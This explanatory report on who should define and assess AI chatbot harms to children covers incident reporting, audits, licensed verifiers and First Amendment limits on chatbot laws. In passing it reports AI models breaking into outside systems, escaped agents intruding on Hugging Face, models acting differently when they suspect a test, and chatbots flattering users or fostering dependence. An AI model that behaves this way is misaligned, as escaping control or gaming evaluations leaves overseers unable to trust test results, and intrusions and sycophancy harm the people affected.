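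Even deciding whether the evidence is strong enough depends on values. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how sure a scientist needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. If an unnecessary rule against flattery would cost users $10 million in lost enjoyment, and failing to adopt a necessary one would cost $50 million in injuries, an official should adopt the rule once the chance that flattery injures children exceeds one in six (10 divided by 60). If the costs were reversed, the chance would have to exceed five in six. Two officials who agree on the evidence could therefore disagree about the rule because they weigh the two mistakes differently.

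Given time and data, technical experts can settle most of the factual question about AI harm, but only a little of the question of value. They can show that a supposed injury doesn't happen, and they can tell legislators the trade-offs they would be making.

### Who holds the evidence

Nobody has all the evidence needed even for the factual question.

| Who | What they have | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
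| Developers | Conversations, test results, the ability to compare versions | A view of users' lives outside the app; a reason to publish bad results |
| Attorneys general | Complaints, subpoenas (legal demands for documents and testimony) | Technical staff; complaints about harms that users don't notice |
| Courts | Opposing experts, testimony under oath | Expertise of their own |
| Government testing institutes | Specialist staff, early access to some models | Users' conversations; usually, the power to demand them |

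Developers have by far the most knowledge to judge AI harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases similar to those in which three Claude models broke into outside systems during tests. Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. No attorney general could run such a search. But Anthropic's earlier and much smaller search had missed a fourth incident, which came to light only after staff started gathering transcripts to share with the outside evaluator METR. A developer can therefore have the records without knowing what is in them, and the prospect of an outside reader seems to have helped Anthropic find what it had missed.

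Attorneys general learn about many problems from complaints, but complaints are a poor way to detect AI sycophancy. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites research suggesting that users are unlikely to notice sycophancy when it happens. An official could subpoena test results instead, but would need to know roughly which results exist and have someone who can interpret them.

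Some states are hiring people with this knowledge. In November 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, created a unit to enforce the state's AI laws, investigate potential harms and help develop policy (StateScoop, *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement*, 2026). A separate office in the Department of Financial Services will register the largest developers and oversee their incident reports (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). This split lets each office specialise, but the lawyers who bring cases will depend on the other office to explain the reports.

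Other officials have less help. In 2025 the FTC's chairman told Congress that he was reducing the agency's staff, which polices most of the American economy, from about 1,300 to about 1,100. For *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council, some of whom described making decisions with whatever knowledge, staff and time they had. The interviews were about the state's own use of AI, but states are unlikely to understand companies' systems better than their own.

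Courts rely on experts whom each side hires to support its case, and a judge decides whether their methods are sound enough for a jury to hear. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court upheld a judge's decision to exclude experts who had used studies of infant mice to explain one electrician's lung cancer. OpenAI's lawyers would probably make a similar objection to an expert who used adults' single conversations to draw conclusions about a child's two months of dependence. Opposing experts are good at exposing weak evidence, but they rarely run new experiments.

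Government testing institutes have the technical experts that attorneys general lack. Britain set up what is now its AI Security Institute in 2023, and the institute's predecessor received an initial £100 million. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes research on more than 30 advanced systems over two years. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American equivalent in 2024. Both institutes have concentrated on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Most people already agree that these outcomes are harms, so the open question is what a model can do. To test whether AI makes children dependent, researchers would need to define dependence and study children for months.

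### What 26 attorneys general asked for

In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general more or less acknowledged the gap when they wrote to Congress asking for federal oversight of safety testing, led by experts in AI model safety and using consistent benchmarks. They also wanted the government to lead the response to AI incidents and publish its findings, and experienced people to make critical safety decisions without pressure to maximise profit (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework*, 2026).

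Their immediate concern was that OpenAI's escaped agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Attorneys general can prosecute a break-in, but they can't easily tell whether the next model is likely to attempt one.

They did not offer to give up any power in exchange. The letter asks Congress not to preempt state laws and to let state officials enforce the federal protections too. That division is sensible if federal experts establish what models do and states decide what to punish. But a company could then pass a federal test and still be sued in Wisconsin over the same behaviour. Companies would call this unfair, and sometimes it would be. However, a model that passes a test for cyberattacks can still cause harm the test did not measure, such as isolating a teenager from other people.

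### Models that suspect a test

Everyone who relies on testing also faces the problem that a model may detect the test. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in a British government test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation in 96% of cases. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, the results are a weaker guide to how it will treat customers.

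A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily act on that thought. Anthropic tried to measure this with tools that read a model's internal activity. A judge then scored each transcript from the company's automated audits on whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong user cheema (2026) complains that the company says little about how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

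A model may behave better in tests than in real use, which would make it look safer than it is. It may also be more reckless than usual when it takes a real system for a fake one. In the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed, the test instructions had wrongly told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access.

An examiner testing a chatbot might write messages from an imaginary lonely teenager. If the messages are too tidy, or get to the point too quickly, the model may treat them as a test and recommend a school counsellor. Examiners can write more convincing messages, but as models get better at detecting tests, records of real conversations become more valuable, and developers hold nearly all of them.

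### Ways to close the gap

Governments can require companies to report incidents, which gives officials facts they would otherwise learn from newspapers or not at all. Under California's SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Sidhu and colleagues note that the EU's deadlines range from two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

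The main objection is that a company can report only what it notices and what the law defines. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services. Those were technical failures, which are much easier to detect than a child's growing dependence on a chatbot. AI also has no widely used system for reporting near misses. American pilots can report theirs confidentially to NASA and usually avoid a penalty for an honest mistake. A similar system for chatbots would probably produce more reports, though a parent might object to a company avoiding a penalty because it reported the problem first.

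Audits go further, because an outsider looks at the company's evidence. SB 1119 already requires them. But an auditor normally checks whether a company has followed a definition, not whether the definition is good, and a company that chooses and pays its auditor has some influence over the result. New York City's law on automated hiring tools is a discouraging precedent. It requires employers to publish bias audits, but lets them judge whether their tools fall under the law. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from 18.

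Independent researchers could ask questions that neither the company nor lawmakers had thought of. The June text of SB 1119 required the attorney general to give qualified researchers access to audit data in anonymised and aggregated form. That would protect children's privacy, but totals can't show how one teenager's conversations changed over two months. Full transcripts could show this, but they would contain some of the most private things a child has written. Even with names removed, the details of a quarrel at school may be enough to identify everyone in it. A workable compromise might let researchers run their analyses on the company's computers and take away only the results, with consent from families for anything more. Companies would still object to the cost and to helping future plaintiffs, and researchers would have to trust that the company had given them all the relevant data.

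The most ambitious proposal is to license private verifiers. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set it out in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would decide what outcomes it wants and license private verifiers to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire a verifier and follow its requirements. Verifiers would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would check their results and withdraw the licence of any that fail.

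This proposal separates value judgments from factual ones better than the others. A legislature might decide that no more than one child user in 10,000 should become seriously dependent on a chatbot each year. One verifier could then analyse samples of conversations while another surveyed families, and legislators wouldn't have to understand either method. Verifiers could also pay higher salaries than governments can.

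The government would still have to know whether the target had been met, and nobody can yet measure serious dependence at that level. Officials who can't judge a developer's evidence may not be able to judge a verifier's either. Verifiers could also compete by being lenient, since developers choose which one to hire. In Europe, private bodies certify many medical devices, and the German firm TÜV Rheinland did so for the French breast implant maker PIP. It visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, announcing every visit, and never inspected the implants, many of which PIP was filling with cheap industrial silicone. A company can hide problems before an announced visit, much as a model can behave differently when it recognises a test.

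Hadfield and Clark answer that a verifier could lose its licence, and therefore its whole business. That is a real deterrent if the government discovers the verifier's leniency in time. But if a model can cause a catastrophe, there might be no clear evidence that the verifier was too lenient until the catastrophe happens.

Under California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, the attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Legislators didn't pass the bill that year, and it does not appear to have become law since. The protection would have given companies a reason to seek certification, but it was also the bill's weakest point. If a certified chatbot injured a child, the family would have found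 it harder to win a lawsuit that might have been the only way to find out what the certifier had missed.

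## What the First Amendment allows

A legislature or official can have good evidence that chatbots harm children and still lose in court if the law restricts speech that the Constitution protects. The First Amendment forbids Congress to abridge "the freedom of speech", and courts apply the same limit to the states. The amendment doesn't bind private companies. OpenAI can train ChatGPT not to flatter teenagers for any reason, but a state that orders OpenAI to do so may have to justify the order to a judge. Developers can therefore define harm more freely than any public body, and they can use the First Amendment to challenge definitions they dislike.

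### Whether a chatbot's replies are speech

A chatbot has no constitutional rights. *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* (Sunstein, 2024) compares it to a toaster in this respect. But a restriction on a chatbot's replies might violate the rights of its developers or users.

Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, argues that when ChatGPT answers a question, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating. Developers want the model to be able to produce almost any statement, including ones they have never considered or would reject, so he thinks its answers are no more their speech than a child's remarks are the parents'. The user isn't speaking either, because users ask in order to get something new. Salib, who advises the Center for AI Safety, is mainly concerned about catastrophes. A law that stops models from explaining how to make a pandemic virus has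 to restrict their output, and he fears that courts applying the strictest constitutional tests would strike down the most effective versions.

Austin and Levy (2025), in *Speech Certainty*, reach a similar conclusion from a narrower principle. They argue that words are a person's speech only if that person knows what the words are at the moment of speaking. A developer can know what ordinary software will display but not what a machine-learning system will, because the system derives its own rules from data and always makes some mistakes.

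Their principle is hard to apply to a developer that controls most of what its model does. OpenAI can't predict any single reply, but it retrained ChatGPT on emotional reliance until the model behaved as the company wanted in 97% of difficult test conversations. OpenAI seems to have expressed something through that 97%, even though it couldn't foresee the other 3%. Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, compares developers to newspaper publishers, who set an editorial direction without writing the articles. A company does something similar when it selects training data, rewards some answers and adds safeguards.

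Volokh puts more weight on the rights of users, as he, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson did in an earlier article in the *Journal of Free Speech Law*. People use chatbots to write things they will publish, and they have a right to receive information. Volokh points out that readers have a protected interest in reading Aristotle even though dead authors have no rights.

Sunstein finds support for listeners' rights in *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972). The government had refused a visa to Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist. Mandel had no right to enter the country, but the Supreme Court accepted that the American professors who wanted to hear him had First Amendment rights at stake. On this reasoning, a law that stopped AI from criticising the president would be unconstitutional because it would violate the rights of people who wanted to read the criticism.

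Salib agrees that listeners have a protected interest, but he thinks judges should review a burden on listening more leniently than a burden on speaking. The precedents don't settle this. The professors lost in *Kleindienst*, on grounds specific to immigration. But in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law that made Americans return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, asks how people could have a right to receive that propaganda but not a chatbot's answer. That argument is hard to rebut when the user is an adult. A 15-year-old's rights are less clear, because courts have long let states keep from minors some material that adults may have.

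### What judges have said so far

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media platforms remove and rank posts. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion treated a platform's decisions about what to exclude from its main feed as expression, even if software carries them out. Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined that opinion but also wrote separately. In a passage that The Volokh Conspiracy reprinted, she accepted that an algorithm can implement the platform owners' choice to exclude a message. She was less sure about an algorithm that shows each user whatever it predicts they will like, or a language model that the owners simply ask to remove "hateful" posts. With the language model, she raised the possibility that no human being has made an expressive choice.

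Volokh counts four justices with such doubts, since Justice Samuel Alito raised a similar question and two others joined him. EPIC's *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* stresses that Kagan needed Barrett's vote for a majority, so lower courts have good reason to take Barrett's doubts seriously.

Judge Anne Conway considered whether chatbot output is speech in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death. The company compared its chatbots to other media that courts protect. Conway replied that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech", according to Courthouse News. She was "not prepared" to call the output speech "at this stage", and left it to the company to support its position with evidence, MLex reported. But she also held that the company could assert its users' right to receive the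 chatbots' "speech", according to the Free Speech Center. The parties settled before she returned to the question.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page by the free speech group FIRE, calls Judge Conway's analysis cursory, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also argues that she got it wrong. The criticism has some merit, because words are normally speech and a judge who doubts that ought to explain why at more length. But Conway did not hold that chatbot output is unprotected, and her finding about users still allows the company to make its best argument.

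California's legislative staff made too much of these doubts when they defended SB 1119. In its analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed Volokh and his co-authors among academics who broadly share Barrett's perspective, and quoted their remark that AI programs have no self to express. It didn't mention that they argue for protection in their article. The staff also adopted Sunstein's sentence "If AI is operating on its own, it can be stopped" as their own position. That sentence ends a passage about speech nobody has a right to, such as libel. Sunstein thinks a law that restricts AI output because of its subject matter is presumptively unconstitutional if people want to read that output. A state would be wiser to assume that a chatbot's replies have some protection and concentrate on justifying the restriction.

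### How closely a judge examines a law

How much justification a state needs depends mostly on what kind of line it has drawn. Sunstein's examples illustrate the first two rows below.

| Kind of law | Example | What the state has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Based on viewpoint | AI may not criticise the president | Almost nothing is enough |
| Based on content | AI may not discuss foreign policy | A compelling goal, pursued in the least restrictive way (strict scrutiny) |
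| Neutral about content | A chatbot may not send children notifications at night | An important goal, without restricting much more speech than necessary (intermediate scrutiny) |
| Aimed at unprotected speech | AI may not produce child sexual abuse material | Usually only that the speech is of that kind |

A ban on "encouraging self-harm" looks content-based, because an official has to read a chatbot's reply to know whether it violates the law. The ban may even be viewpoint-based, since replies that discourage self-harm remain legal. A very similar law has failed, even though most people would think such a ban obviously justified.

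In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), a nurse had posed online as a suicidal young woman and urged strangers to kill themselves. Minnesota's highest court struck down the parts of a criminal statute that covered "advising" and "encouraging" suicide, but let the state punish "assisting" it. Massachusetts's highest court was more willing to punish words in *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), upholding the manslaughter conviction of a young woman who, at 17, had pressed her boyfriend by phone to go through with his suicide. A chatbot law's ban on encouraging suicide has a better chance than Minnesota's statute did, because it protects children and doesn't threaten anyone with prison. But a state can't be certain of winning even on this, the least controversial item in any chatbot law.

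Under strict scrutiny, a state also needs good evidence that the speech causes the harm. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The state's studies showed at best a small correlation between the games and aggression, and the Court wanted proof of causation. Researchers have at least run experiments on sycophancy, but mostly on adults. A state would probably lose if it justified a ban on flattery by the small drop in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues measured. Transcripts in which a chatbot helped a child plan a suicide would be far better evidence, but they would support a much narrower law.

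### Why states say they are regulating design

A law about how a product works can avoid strict scrutiny if it applies regardless of what the product says. States therefore have a strong reason to describe chatbot laws as regulating product design. Conway's ruling helped them by letting Garcia's claims proceed as complaints about defects in the app.

The Supreme Court has since made it harder for states to relabel speech as treatment. Colorado had banned licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, and argued that the ban regulated treatment and affected speech only incidentally. In *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided on March 31, 2026, the Court rejected this argument 8-1 in the case of a counsellor who only talks to her clients, according to Haynes Boone's *Supreme Court Holds Strict Scrutiny Applies to Colorado Conversion Therapy Law* (2026). The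 justices sent the case back for strict scrutiny, and SCOTUSblog reported that they had strongly hinted the ban would fail.

NetChoice's *SCOTUS to Colorado* concludes that a government can't rename speech as "conduct" and then censor it. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Chiles v. Salazar* warns that the decision weakens states' power to protect children from harmful therapy. The majority called its ruling narrow, but litigants were using it in other disputes by July, according to *How Litigants Are Testing Conversion Therapy Ruling's Scope* (Graves, Weinstein and Hedlin, 2026).

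*Chiles* makes Colorado's chatbot rules harder to defend. Like the therapy ban, the rules treat speech to a child differently depending on what it encourages. A chatbot may tell the 15-year-old to spend more time with friends, but not to spend less. The state can answer that a counsellor, unlike a chatbot, is a person with views of her own. That difference is real, but it would matter less to a judge who agreed with Volokh that readers' rights are enough to protect the speech.

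A ruling on August 5, 2026 gives states more encouragement. California's SB 976 bars platforms from showing minors "addictive feeds", which select posts using a person's past behaviour, unless a parent consents. It also limits a minor's feed to an hour a day by default. Meta, TikTok and YouTube asked Judge Edward Davila to block key parts of the law, and he refused. He agreed that removing posts about self-harm expresses a value judgment. But he wrote that a personalised feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the judge's example of a platform that promotes cat videos because an algorithm predicts that a user will watch them, not because its executives admire cats.

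A federal judge in Virginia ruled the other way on a law that limited under-16s to an hour a day on each social media app unless a parent changed the setting. She concluded that the state probably couldn't put lawful speech behind a limit that only a parent could lift. For example, the law would cut off a child watching a long church service on YouTube but not one watching religious programmes on a streaming service.

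These decisions are hard to reconcile completely, but the laws differ. California's one-hour limit applies to algorithmically personalised feeds, while Virginia's applied to almost everything on the app. SB 1119's two-hour limit on companion chatbots is closer to Virginia's because it covers homework help as well as personal conversations. A state could defend such a limit more easily if it covered only the features the state thinks make children dependent.

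The 15-year-old's chatbot can fairly be called a "mirror" because it mostly reflected the teenager's own distrust. But unlike a feed, which arranges other people's posts, a chatbot writes its own sentences. A judge who followed Davila might look at how the company trained the chatbot. If the company rewarded whatever users rated highly, the result would resemble the cat videos. If it trained the model on a long statement of values, as Anthropic does with Claude's constitution, the company could plausibly argue that the replies express those values. The developers that think hardest about how their models should treat people may therefore have the best free speech claims against a state that wants something different.

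### When an official draws the line

A ban on telling children to keep secrets from their parents is content-based no matter who writes it. Who decides still matters, because an official with a loosely defined power can use it against speakers they dislike, and outsiders may never be able to prove that they did.

Judges are especially wary of officials who must give permission before anyone can speak. Maryland once required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that the board, not the cinema, must go to court promptly and prove that a film is unprotected. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Court struck down a city ordinance that let a mayor refuse permits for newspaper vending boxes almost at will. A newspaper that needed a permit every year might soften its coverage of the mayor, and a mayor who refused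 a permit because of that coverage could give some other, acceptable reason.

Colorado's draft rules don't require permission to release a chatbot, so *Freedman* doesn't apply directly. The attorney general would have to accuse an operator afterwards and persuade a judge. *Lakewood* is more relevant because the draft's six behaviours are only examples, so an operator that had publicly criticised the attorney general might worry about being accused over a behaviour that isn't listed.

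The rule still gives the office less freedom than the statute alone does. Under *Lakewood*, binding official interpretations can limit an official's discretion, as can the law's own text, so an official can save a vague statute by writing rules. If Colorado's office turned its six examples into a closed list, HB 26-1263 would be easier to defend with the rule than without it.

The state board in the first version of California's AB 1064 would have been much more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, because it would have decided which AI products children could use at all. Letting an official add harms to a list is less risky than creating such a board, but riskier than Colorado's office. Legislators could reduce the risk by setting criteria for additions and delaying each one until companies have had time to ask a court to review it. A statute with a fixed list mostly avoids the problem,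 although prosecutors can still choose whom to sue.

Officials can also restrict speech without making a rule. A Rhode Island commission once sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for under-18s. The commission couldn't ban a book, but it thanked distributors in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer would then visit to ask what they had done. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship.

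The Court applied the same principle unanimously in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). It let the National Rifle Association sue a New York regulator who had allegedly threatened insurance companies to make them drop the group over its support for gun rights. Officials may try to persuade companies and may warn them about real violations, but they can't threaten companies to suppress views the officials dislike.

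The letter that 42 attorneys general sent to AI companies about sycophancy and delusions looks uncomfortably like the Rhode Island notices. The attorneys general had the power to sue the companies, and they set a deadline and mentioned possible violations. Existing law covers some of what they described, such as sexual exploitation of children, and warning people about illegal conduct is part of a prosecutor's job. Their objections to humanlike replies and to validating a user's doubts were harder to justify, because neither is generally illegal. The FTC's proposed statement on accuracy carries a similar risk, since a developer might change its model's political answers just to avoid an investigation.

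A company that thinks such a letter is unconstitutional has to sue officials who might otherwise leave the company alone, and few companies will want to do that. A rule or statute is better for companies because they can challenge its text openly, often through a trade association. But officials can also use a rule to apply informal pressure. Colorado's promise to concentrate on "egregious" violations makes the attorney general's goodwill more valuable, and a company might change a lawful product to keep that goodwill.

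Vagueness is a danger for all public definitions of harm. A law is void for vagueness if people can't tell what it forbids, or if officials can enforce it however they like, and judges apply the doctrine more strictly when speech is involved. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down provisions of a federal law meant to protect children online, partly because the law didn't define "indecent." Sunstein gives the example of a law that only stops AI from producing unprotected speech. Even that law could be void, because First Amendment doctrine is too complicated for anyone to follow as a rule.

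FIRE's *Same old playbook, new target* objects on related grounds to New York's S 5668, a bill that would fine chatbot providers when a "misleading" or "harmful" reply demonstrably harms a user. The word "harmful" gives an engineer almost no guidance, and an official could apply it to advice that happened to turn out badly.

Some items in the chatbot laws are much clearer. A company can test whether its model claims to be human. It is harder to say when praise becomes excessive, and harder still to say what counts as "simulating emotional dependence", which is why Hawaii's attorney general's office wanted to delete that phrase. Colorado's draft rule improves on its statute here too, because "encouraging secrecy" is clearer to an engineer than "dependence". A warning letter can't be void, since it binds nobody, but companies that take a loosely worded letter seriously will tend to remove too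 much.

These limits also apply when courts decide private lawsuits. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the Supreme Court threw out a jury's award against a church that had picketed a soldier's funeral, partly because "outrageousness" is so subjective that jurors could punish views they disliked. A jury deciding whether a chatbot was too agreeable has much of the same freedom. Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, accepts that AI speech is protected but thinks courts should consider the purpose of a legal claim and how it would affect speech. Under that approach, the First Amendment would be less likely to block a family's lawsuit over a missing parental control than one over the chatbot's opinion of their child's friends.

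### Making companies assess and report harm

A state might try to avoid the First Amendment limits on restricting a chatbot's output by instead requiring the company to assess and report the risks. That also raises a First Amendment problem, because the right to speak includes a right not to speak, and the government generally can't make people express opinions.

California's Age-Appropriate Design Code required online businesses to report on whether their services could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful" content, and to plan how to reduce the risk. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment. The judges thought California was in effect using companies as its censors, because a company had to form an opinion about which lawful speech was bad for children, give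 that opinion to the state on request, and then act on it.

Weeks later, in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the same court ruled against a law that made social media companies tell the attorney general how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The state said it only wanted transparency, but the court applied strict scrutiny because deciding whether a post counts as hate speech means taking a position on a controversial subject. California later settled and agreed not to enforce those parts of the law.

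States have more freedom to require businesses to disclose plain facts about a product. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state may require a business to include "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in its advertising if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. A notice that a chatbot is not human fits this standard fairly well. NetChoice relied on the distinction when it asked Colorado's attorney general to limit the disclosures required by the state's other new AI law to factual and uncontroversial content.

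SB 1119 requires operators to assess and reduce the risk of severe psychological harm to children, which exposes it to an argument based on *NetChoice v. Bonta*. If the risk comes from what the chatbot says, an operator's lawyer will argue that SB 1119 repeats the design code. California can reply that SB 1119 covers injuries caused by the company's own product, whereas the design code asked companies to judge content in general, much of it made by other people. It can add that privacy breaches and financial losses often have nothing to do with opinions. These are good arguments, but they help least with the section on psychological harm, which matters most to the 15-year-old.

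A state can reduce the risk by asking for measurements. "How many child users exceeded two hours a day?" and "In what share of your tests did the model tell a child to keep a secret?" both have factual answers, although in the second the state has chosen which secrets to ask about. Any answer to "Is your chatbot emotionally harmful?" is an opinion. Colorado's annual reports would be easier to defend if the attorney general kept to factual questions.

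### Colorado, Minnesota and Arkansas

Companies have already used several of these arguments to challenge state laws. In April 2026 xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued over Colorado's original AI Act, which required reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. xAI said the act would force it to change Grok's output to match the state's views on a disputed political subject. The Justice Department joined the challenge. The case led to a stay of the act, which legislators repealed in May, so no judge decided whether a duty to prevent discriminatory output compels speech.

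That argument is weak when an employer uses the system to rank job applicants, because a law against discriminatory hiring regulates the hiring, not the employer's opinion. It is much stronger when the same duty affects how a general chatbot answers questions about race or sex. A legislature could avoid part of the dispute by applying the duty only to decisions such as hiring and not to chatbot conversations.

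xAI has also sued over Minnesota's ban on nudification, which means using AI to turn an ordinary picture of someone into a fake nude. Minnesota has chosen a harm with an identifiable victim and little connection to public debate. Volokh suggests that sexual deepfakes made without consent may fall within an exception to the First Amendment. Sunstein thinks a ban on deepfakes is best treated as content-neutral, since it depends on how someone made the image and not on its message. Either view would help the state.

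Banning a tool that can make forbidden images is harder to defend than banning the images themselves. A general image generator can make millions of lawful pictures, and a developer can rarely guarantee that no user will get a forbidden one. Newsom had the same worry about chatbots "foreseeably capable" of harm. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court wouldn't let a city punish a bookseller for an obscene book he didn't know was obscene, because booksellers facing that risk would stock only what they had inspected. Barthold applies the case to AI and argues that pressure on a developer to censor itself becomes a restriction on the public. A duty to take reasonable precautions would put much less pressure on developers than liability for every failure.

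An Arkansas law defines harm by its results. According to MediaPost's *NetChoice To Court* (2026), the law would bar social media platforms from using algorithms or features that could "cause" suicide, drug purchases, eating disorders or addiction to the platform. A federal judge blocked it in December 2025, partly for vagueness, and NetChoice was still challenging it in court in October 2026.

Naming the injury, as the Arkansas law does, isn't enough. Everyone understands what suicide is, but a platform can't know in advance which feature will contribute to one person's suicide among millions of users. A post about dieting might help one teenager and make another ill. SB 1119's list of outputs misses some injuries, but a company at least knows what to test for. The Arkansas law is both broader and less clear because it tries to cover every cause of a serious harm.

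### Which drafting choices survive best

No court has yet reviewed a companion chatbot law in full, so any ranking of which provisions are easiest to defend is partly a guess. Based on existing cases, the most defensible provisions change a product's settings, and the least defensible require someone to judge the emotional quality of a reply.

| Provision | Chance of surviving | Main difficulty |
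|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is an AI | Good | Does little against flattery |
| Memory and night-time notifications off by default for children | Fairly good | Parents or children may turn them on |
| Ban on sexual content with children | Good if it follows existing legal definitions | Misses dependence |
| Reasonable measures against encouraging suicide | Fairly good | Content-based, and perhaps viewpoint-based |
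| Daily time limit | Uncertain | Restricts harmless conversations too |
| Ban on excessive flattery or encouraging reliance | Doubtful | Content-based and vague, with thin evidence on children |
| General ban on "harmful" replies | Poor | Too vague and too broad |

Thayer (2026), in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, also favours rules that don't depend on content, and recommends that states require accounts, age checks and parental controls. He relies on *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify users' ages. But that law covered material that states may already keep from children, and most chatbot conversations don't contain such material. NetChoice told Colorado that courts had repeatedly blocked age-verification laws for online services, including in three of its own cases. A state would be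 safer letting companies estimate age in several ways, as Colorado's draft does, than requiring identification from every adult user.

Narrowing a law can expose it to a new First Amendment challenge. Thayer thinks a rule covering all chatbots would probably count as content-neutral. California's and Hawaii's laws cover only chatbots suited to social or emotional conversation. Legislators narrowed these laws partly to spare ordinary products, but a company can argue that they single out conversations by subject. A definition based on features, such as memory across sessions and messages the user didn't ask for, would be easier to defend, but it would also cover some products that nobody worries about.

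When a legislature restricts particular replies, it should list those replies itself, keep the list short and tie each item to evidence of serious injury. The list should name "telling a child to hide suicidal thoughts from adults" rather than "fostering unhealthy attachment". An official can then explain the items in binding rules and bring cases before a judge. This gives companies fair notice and leaves officials less room to retaliate than a general power to identify new harms would. But nobody can act quickly on a harm the list doesn't cover, except under older laws on deception and negligence.

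In the 15-year-old's case, the provisions most likely to survive a First Amendment challenge are those that don't depend on the content of the conversation. With memory off, the chatbot would at least have started each night without the previous night's grievances. The replies that did the damage are ordinary sentences that a friend might say, so a state will struggle to ban them. Legislators can still try, provided each restriction can stand alone. The June text of SB 1119 had a severability clause, which keeps the rest of a law in force if a judge strikes down one part, so a court could have struck down the ban on flattery and left the limit on memory in place.
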